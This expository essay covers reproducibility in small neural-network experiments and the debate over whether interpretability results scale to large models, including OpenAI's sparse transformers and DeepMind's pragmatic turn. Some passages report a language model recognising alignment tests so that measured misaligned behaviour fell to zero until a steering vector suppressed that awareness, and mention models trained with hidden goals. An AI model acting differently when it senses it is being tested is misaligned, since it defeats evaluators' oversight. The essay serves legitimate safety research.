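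Such reconstructions depend on the published numbers being right. ERAN's documentation lists the MNIST network ConvBig as having up to 35,000 neurons in one place and 48,064 in another.

### Details that reverse a result

A missing architectural detail matters only if the result depends on it, but readers can't tell whether it does without trying the alternatives. In several experiments, the alternatives led to opposite conclusions.

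Blalock and colleagues pruned more than 800 networks with their own software to compare simple rules for choosing which weights to delete. A magnitude rule deletes the weights closest to zero, while a gradient rule deletes the weights whose value times gradient is closest to zero. Either rule can compare all the weights in the network (global) or only those in the same layer (layerwise). On a VGG network for CIFAR-10, the global gradient rule consistently beat the layerwise magnitude rule. On ResNet-56, with the same dataset, the order was reversed, so someone who tested only one of these networks would have chosen the wrong rule for the other.

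The best-known test of network size comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) compared three fully connected designs common in the literature for the policy network, which chooses the actions. The hidden layers had 64 and 64 neurons; 100, 50 and 25; or 400 and 300. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the network has 17 inputs and 6 outputs, so the three designs have 5,702, 8,281 and 129,306 parameters. They also compared three activation functions: tanh, ReLU and a variant of ReLU.

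These choices had large effects on the rewards, and the effects differed between algorithms and between tasks. A large network could also require a different learning rate or other settings. So if one paper tests algorithm A with the small network and another tests algorithm B with the large one, readers can learn little about the algorithms from the difference in reward. Reporting the layer sizes lets readers notice this problem but doesn't remove it.

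Experiments on representations are sensitive in the same way. Two examples are the misread layer sizes of the 12-10-7-5-4-3-2 network and the residual connection in the 50-neuron network. The published description of the 50-neuron network was complete, though, so anyone who followed it would have rebuilt the network exactly and reproduced the misleading score.

### Missing seeds, training settings and code

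Different omissions from a paper cause different problems for replication. Blalock and colleagues define an architecture as a family of functions f(x; ·) and a model as one member of that family, f(x; W), with particular weights W. If the architecture is unclear, a replicator may search the wrong family. If only the training is unclear, the replicator has the right family, but training may reach a different part of it.

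| What is missing | What stays unknown | What a replicator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which function a given set of weights produces | Build every network that fits the description |
| Training settings | Which weights training tends to reach | Try a range of settings |
| Seed | Which weights one particular run reached | Run many seeds and report the spread |
| Code and software versions | Details that nobody thought to report | Obtain the original code |

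A missing seed is the easiest omission to deal with. A general claim should not depend on the seed of a single run, and if it does, repeating the experiment with other seeds will show it. In one of the pruning experiments on the VGG network, changing only the random batches changed the accuracy from 88 to 61 per cent. Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times on HalfCheetah with different seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups looked as if they came from different algorithms. In both cases, the original seed would only have let others reproduce one lucky or unlucky run.

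Training settings are harder to account for, because repeating runs with the wrong setting doesn't help. Blalock and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-56, the first with a learning rate ten times as high as the second, and pruned both with the global and the layerwise magnitude rule. The rules did about equally well on the first copy, but the global rule did better on the second when many weights were removed. Nearly all pruning papers report the change in accuracy from the original network, alongside or instead of accuracy itself, which only partly corrects for different starting networks. By that measure, the layerwise rule on the second copy appeared better than the global rule on the first, although it was never better when both rules started from the same copy.

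Settings matter even when a study measures only speed. Singh and colleagues tested three MNIST networks that have the ConvSmall architecture but were trained differently. With the same method as before, two of them took about 0.08 milliseconds per image and the third took 0.44. The third was probably slower because it was processed in batches of 10 images instead of 100, which readers can work out only because the list includes the batch sizes.

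Different software libraries can give different accuracies for the same architecture and dataset. Blalock and colleagues therefore doubt that a paper can control for everything unless it uses the same code as the methods it compares with and averages over enough runs. They found arguably only two papers that did both, and neither introduced a new method.

The four kinds of omission can also combine. Publishing a seed helps little if the architecture is unclear, because a network with a different number of weights uses the random numbers differently. In the padding example, the hidden neurons have either 3,136 or 1,600 inputs. Common initialisation schemes scale the starting weights by one over the square root of the number of inputs, so the smaller network's weights start out 1.4 times as large. The two networks then differ in training as well as structure, even if all the other code is identical.

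### What a sufficient description contains

A good model is the table of layers in *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022), a collection of small trained networks for research on what weights reveal. Its small convolutional network for MNIST has 2,464 parameters, and readers can check the total:

| Layer | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 filters, 5 by 5 | 24 × 24 × 8 | 8 × (25 + 1) = 208 |
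| Pooling, 2 by 2 | 12 × 12 × 8 | 0 |
| 6 filters, 5 by 5 | 8 × 8 × 6 | 6 × (8 × 25 + 1) = 1,206 |
| Pooling, 2 by 2 | 4 × 4 × 6 | 0 |
| 4 filters, 2 by 2 | 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 | 4 × (6 × 4 + 1) = 100 |
| Hidden layer | 20 | 36 × 20 + 20 = 740 |
| Output layer | 10 | 20 × 10 + 10 = 210 |
| Whole network | | 2,464 |

Here the parameter total rules out size-preserving padding in any of the three convolutional layers, because such padding would send more than 36 values to the hidden layer and raise the total. Padding the first two layers this way, for example, would give 4,624 parameters. Both pooling steps divide their input evenly, so it makes no difference whether they round up or down.

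The total parameter count does not fully determine the network, because it is the same for tanh and ReLU, and for max and average pooling. With average pooling, the order of pooling and ReLU also matters. If a block contains −3, 1, 1 and 1, averaging first and then applying ReLU gives 0, while applying ReLU first gives 0.75. Max pooling gives 1 in either order.

For a small network, a sufficient description of the architecture therefore needs only a few lines:

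- the shape of the input and any rescaling of it
- every layer in order, with its size and, for convolutions and pooling, the filter size, step and padding
- the activation function after each layer, including the output layer
- any biases left out, normalisation layers, connections that skip layers, and weights that are fixed or shared
- the number of parameters in each layer, and the total

The last item adds no new information if the others are correct, but it helps catch errors because a mistake in either the description or the count will usually make them disagree. The 800-unit layer would have been easy to spot next to a total of 431,080. For very simple networks, such as the toy model of superposition, a formula can replace the list.

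A paper should describe the training separately, including the loss, the optimiser and its settings, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of seeds. Blalock and colleagues recommend listing the exact architectures, datasets and measurements in one structured place instead of scattering them through the results. They also recommend reporting averages and standard deviations over several runs, and using the same code and data handling for every method compared.

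### Whether released code is enough

Published code settles many disputes, since it has to specify every layer to run. Blalock and colleagues could show that the 800-unit layer was a mistake only because Caffe's files were public. Saxe and colleagues ruled out a simple failure to replicate the bottleneck experiment by first running the original code and obtaining the original result.

But code has to stay available and keep working. The missing "VGG-S" shows that a link to a public collection can stop being useful. A program may also rely on a library's defaults for padding or biases, which may change in a later version. Henderson and colleagues compared several public implementations of the same reinforcement learning algorithms and got very different rewards, apparently because of differences that the papers had not described. Nobody could tell which implementation counted as the published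 algorithm, even though the code specified each one exactly.

Publishing the trained weights resolves some of the ambiguity, because their shapes show the number of filters and neurons. They don't show the padding, activation functions or pooling. An ONNX file records these too, because it stores the network's operations along with its weights. SRI Lab at ETH Zurich distributes many of its networks in this format. Including the outputs for a few fixed inputs would let others confirm that they have loaded the network correctly.

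Code also doesn't show which details the authors consider essential. The code of the 50-neuron network contained the residual connection, but someone reading it had no reason to suspect that this one line produced the result. Rebuilding an experiment from the written description is a better test of which details matter, because the second group will make different choices wherever the description leaves something out. If they get the same result, those choices probably don't matter. Otherwise, the two groups can use the original code to change one choice at a time until they find the one responsible. With a network that trains in minutes, they can try them all.

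## The dispute over applying results from small networks to large ones

A complete description lets others reproduce a result on the same small network, but it doesn't show whether the result holds in a model a million times larger. Safety researchers disagree about how to approach that question. Some think researchers must understand small models before they can understand large ones. Others think researchers choose toy tasks because they are easy to explain, and that this work should have produced better tools by now.

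### The case for starting small

ARC argues that a full explanation of a language model would have to cover the tasks of ARC's small AlgZoo networks, since language models can easily perform those tasks too. Researchers who can't explain one of these tasks in a network with 432 parameters are hardly ready to explain a model with billions. ARC thinks fully understanding networks of a few hundred parameters probably has to become "pretty easy" before researchers can fully understand language models. It also thinks ambitious researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding very complex models and too little into fully understanding slightly complex ones.

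The argument assumes that smaller networks are easier to explain, which isn't always true. In a network with 16 neurons, each neuron may have to serve several purposes, while a wide network has enough neurons to handle those purposes separately. ARC's own method for estimating the average output of random networks works best when the networks are wide. Failure to explain a network with 432 parameters is a bad sign, but it doesn't show that every larger network is harder to explain.

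Other defenders compare small networks to the peas in which Gregor Mendel discovered the rules of inheritance. Pea plants have traits that are easy to isolate and count, so Mendel could see a pattern that is harder to see in more complicated cases. On this view, researchers should look for principles in small networks and then check which ones also hold in large networks. That check can be difficult, as it is in genetics. Mendel's rules hold in people, but his simple ratios don't appear in a trait like height, which depends on thousands of genetic variants. Similarly, superposition could occur in language models even if nobody ever finds in them the pentagons that features form in some small networks.

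Neuroscientists have a similar debate. The Transmitter points out that networks with one to four neurons can solve many of the simple tasks that researchers use to study decisions, and questions what anyone can learn from Centaur, a model with more than 70 billion parameters that imitates people on such tasks. Beer, Barwich and Severino (2024), in *Milking a spherical cow*, add that models play many roles in science, although neuroscientists tend to favour those that fit data and make specific predictions. This defence of small models applies only partly to AI safety. A neuroscientist who wants to explain a simple behaviour can choose the smallest model that shows it, but safety researchers want to explain the large model itself, so a smaller one that behaves similarly on a few tasks can't replace it.

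### The case against toy problems

Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, made the opposite case in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence, which he discussed in an interview with Filan (2023). Casper complained that researchers rarely explain why they chose their tasks, so they may have tried several and reported the one that worked. The tasks also tend to have solutions that a person could write as a short program, which makes it easy to guess what the network is doing, whereas engineers use neural networks for problems where nobody can write such a program. Producing the explanations also takes experts much manual work, which becomes impractical for large models.

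Casper's main complaint was that, after roughly six years of this research, he saw no trend towards tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He wanted work on toy models to continue, but as a smaller share of the field, and he wanted benchmarks with practical goals. One benchmark he helped develop tests whether interpretability tools can find Trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone has planted in a network.

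Defenders replied that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that later helped with real problems, in ways that were hard to predict. Casper agreed that this had happened, but he thought toy problems in interpretability are qualitatively easier than real ones because a person can supply the hypothesis. He also thought researchers should eventually be able to show practical gains.

The claim that toy tasks are easy to explain has not held up well. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face. A person would add the two numbers and subtract the size of the clock if necessary. The network used an unexpected method based on Fourier analysis, which treats each number as an angle. It can then get the sum from identities such as

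cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

So a researcher can know a short program for the task and still not know which program the network learned. ARC had the same difficulty when it couldn't match most neurons of its 432-parameter network to its hand-built version. These cases make small networks a more serious test than Casper suggested. They also support his worry about scale, since experts working by hand have made little progress on networks much larger than a few dozen parameters.

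Some of the field's defenders share part of the criticism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University argues that deep causal theories always prove useful eventually, but he urges researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy ones.

### How a result can fail to carry over

Some phenomena exist only in large models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, gives an example. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A digit classifier cannot recognise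 that it is being tested, so nobody could have studied this problem in one. The Transmitter similarly concedes that, in vision, only deep networks build up from edges to shapes to objects.

A toy task can also lack structure that real data have. For example, adding correlations between features changed how the toy model of superposition arranged them. Researchers can add such structure one piece at a time and check whether the result still holds. But they can only add structure they know about, and a large model may depend on regularities in language that nobody has described.

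Small and large networks sometimes show the same effect for different reasons. In subliminal learning, a steering vector accounts for much of the effect in some language models but almost none of it in the digit classifier. A defence that removes the vector might therefore work in those language models and fail in the classifier. Seeing the effect again in a large model doesn't show that it has the same cause as in the small one. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the proposed cause in the large model and check whether the effect disappears.

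The designer can also build in the result without noticing. The 50-neuron network scored well because of a residual connection, so the first interpretation of its score was wrong even for the small network. Changing the small network one piece at a time is much more likely to expose such a mistake than testing large models, where a negative result would have many possible explanations.

### What each use requires

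How much these failures matter depends on what researchers want from the small network.

| Use | What has to carry over to large models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting a universal claim | Nothing | ReLU networks that generalised without compressing |
| Checking a method against a known answer | The reason the method works or fails | Sparse autoencoders that missed the true features |
| Predicting what large models do | The mechanism and the conditions it needs | Loss that halves when width doubles |

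One small network that generalises well without compressing its input is enough to refute the claim that every network that generalises well compresses its input. It doesn't settle whether most large networks compress, so a theorist can still defend that weaker claim. Small networks also can't confirm a universal claim, as the revision of the lottery ticket hypothesis showed.

When a method is tested on a small network, failure is more informative than success. The Transmitter argues that if a method fails on a toy model, it is hard to imagine why the problem would vanish at scale. This presumption is sensible, especially when the method fails on a clean task with the correct settings. Methods that average over many neurons, such as ARC's for random networks, are exceptions, because they should do badly on narrow networks and improve with width. Success on a toy model is weak evidence that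 a method will work at scale, since a method that handles five features may not handle millions.

Using a small network to predict how a large one will behave requires the most evidence. For example, the toy model's rule relating loss to width roughly fits language models, but other causes could produce the same curve. A prediction is more convincing if it would be surprising without the proposed mechanism, and if researchers state it before they look at the large model.

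### Small language models and planted behaviour

Small language models are an option between artificial tasks and frontier models, since they have the same kinds of layers as large language models and learn from text. Pythia-70m, with about 70 million parameters, is some 260 times the size of the digit network used for subliminal learning but still small enough for a university group to use. It belongs to a family of models trained on the same data, so researchers can measure how an effect changes with size. A trend across several sizes is better evidence about large models than a result at one size, although the trend would not hold if a behaviour appeared suddenly at a larger size.

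*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by DeepMind's team, recommends starting in settings that resemble important aspects of future systems. It excludes not only toy models but also tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small. It warns that researchers in such artificial settings can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It accepts that projects in these settings can be great, but holds them to a higher standard.

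Another option is to train a large language model to have a hidden goal, then ask colleagues who don't know the goal to discover it. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Because the experimenters know which goal they trained in, they can check whether a method finds it in a model of realistic size. But they don't know which weights carry the goal or how, so a claim about the mechanism remains as hard to check as in any other large model. DeepMind's team counts better model organisms among the recent advances that made its new approach possible, but leaves them off its list of recommended starting points because they are artificial.

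### Wide networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with thousands of neurons in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the share they kept over the first half of training.

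Most of their models have eight layers and a width of 2,048. In the sparsest ones, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A model of that shape with the usual proportions has about 400 million weights, so about 400,000 would be nonzero, roughly as many weights as in the digit classifier with padding. The sparsest models are therefore as wide as a medium-sized language model but have about as many nonzero weights as a toy network, so their size depends on which measure is used.

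The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. They held every activation outside the circuit at its average value. At the same overall prediction loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task. This check matters because pruning alone can produce a working subnetwork from random weights, so a circuit that works in isolation might not be the one the model uses.

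The simplest circuit they described has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that responds to any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

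Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. This suggests that the model could fail on long nested lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Suppose the signal is 1 at each open bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list of the same length with one open bracket has an average of 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, below that of the short flat list. Gao and colleagues found that the whole model, not just the circuit, failed to close long nested lists correctly. They could also make it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment beforehand.

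The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. This is some of the best evidence that findings in sparse models can apply to dense ones, because the prediction came from a circuit and would have been hard to guess from the task. The evidence is still indirect, since a dense model might lose track of brackets in long lists for some other reason. These dense models were also far less capable than frontier models.

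For a more direct test, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with maps called bridges that translate between their activations. They changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, which concerned the colon at the end of certain lines of code. Both examples involved four-layer models and a signal the researchers had picked by hand.

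### What sparsity costs

Making a model sparser at a fixed total size shrinks its circuits but makes it worse at predicting text. Adding width while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. This supports the objection to ARC's assumption about size, since a larger network can be easier to explain than a smaller one.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and sparse models fill most of each block with zeros. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues expect sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach frontier capabilities. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

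The explanations are incomplete even at this size. Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Part of the training data was code that other language models had written to be simple and repetitive, so the circuits may be tidier than those ordinary code would produce. The design also includes a dense table of about 4.2 million entries that records which token tends to follow which. The table means the sparse weights don't need to store these frequencies, but describing the model only as sparse leaves out this table, which is its largest set of nonzero numbers.

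Later work looked beyond hand-picked circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested single weights in OpenAI's model, in a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. This answers part of the objection about selection, but explaining individual weights is still some way from explaining how they work together.

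### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

In late 2025 these disagreements became a debate about the goals of mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind's team announced that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argued for studying today's models through tasks that have a measurable result and bear on a concrete safety problem. The team's main example is suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. A simple steering vector suppressed it, and sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, did no better.

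The team gave several reasons for doubting that full understanding is achievable. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with substantial errors. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Current models also act over many steps and use outside tools, so there is more to explain than before. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports no sign that inherently interpretable models will become efficient enough for frontier use, and the inefficiency of OpenAI's sparse models so far supports this.

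Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao expects future AI systems to look very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of seeing when it will stop working. Gao's plan starts with an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, which had about 117 million parameters, and then moves to one as capable as GPT-2. The small models, which need not grow into frontier models, are meant to reveal recurring patterns that researchers can look for elsewhere and to suggest more efficient methods for finding them.

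Gao illustrates progress by comparing the sparse models with a well-known circuit from 2022, which explained one simple behaviour of GPT-2 Small with over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. The sparse models needed about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The comparison favours the new work, as Gao partly concedes, because the earlier researchers explained a model that already existed, whereas OpenAI trained its models to be easy to explain. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests of an explanation. Gao sees this as a reason to improve the techniques, but a pragmatist could equally see it as a reason to work on something else.

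One critic replied that people cannot fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed more detail about the world than a person can hold. The critic saw little difference between the ambitious approach and the pragmatic one if researchers settle for partial explanations that are more reliable than current ones. Another commenter wanted to start with simpler models than Gao did, understanding one-layer models completely before moving on to two layers and then four. ARC avoids the first objection by not requiring that a person understand the explanation. It calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not interpretability. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the work as "an ambitious bet".

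Both camps depend on results carrying over to systems that nobody can study yet. DeepMind's team works on current frontier models because it expects the first truly dangerous systems to resemble them. Gao looks for principles that should hold even if they don't. Which approach is better depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. DeepMind's team says it wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five. Someone who expects dangerous systems that soon would gain little from a programme that must first work its way up to GPT-1. Gao's slower approach looks better if there is more time, or if AI systems can do much of the research.

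Gao and colleagues suggest using bridges to connect a sparse model to a frontier model on only a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal. This would serve both aims. It would need far less computation than explaining the whole model, and researchers could apply the pragmatists' standard by checking whether it detects deception better than simpler methods do.
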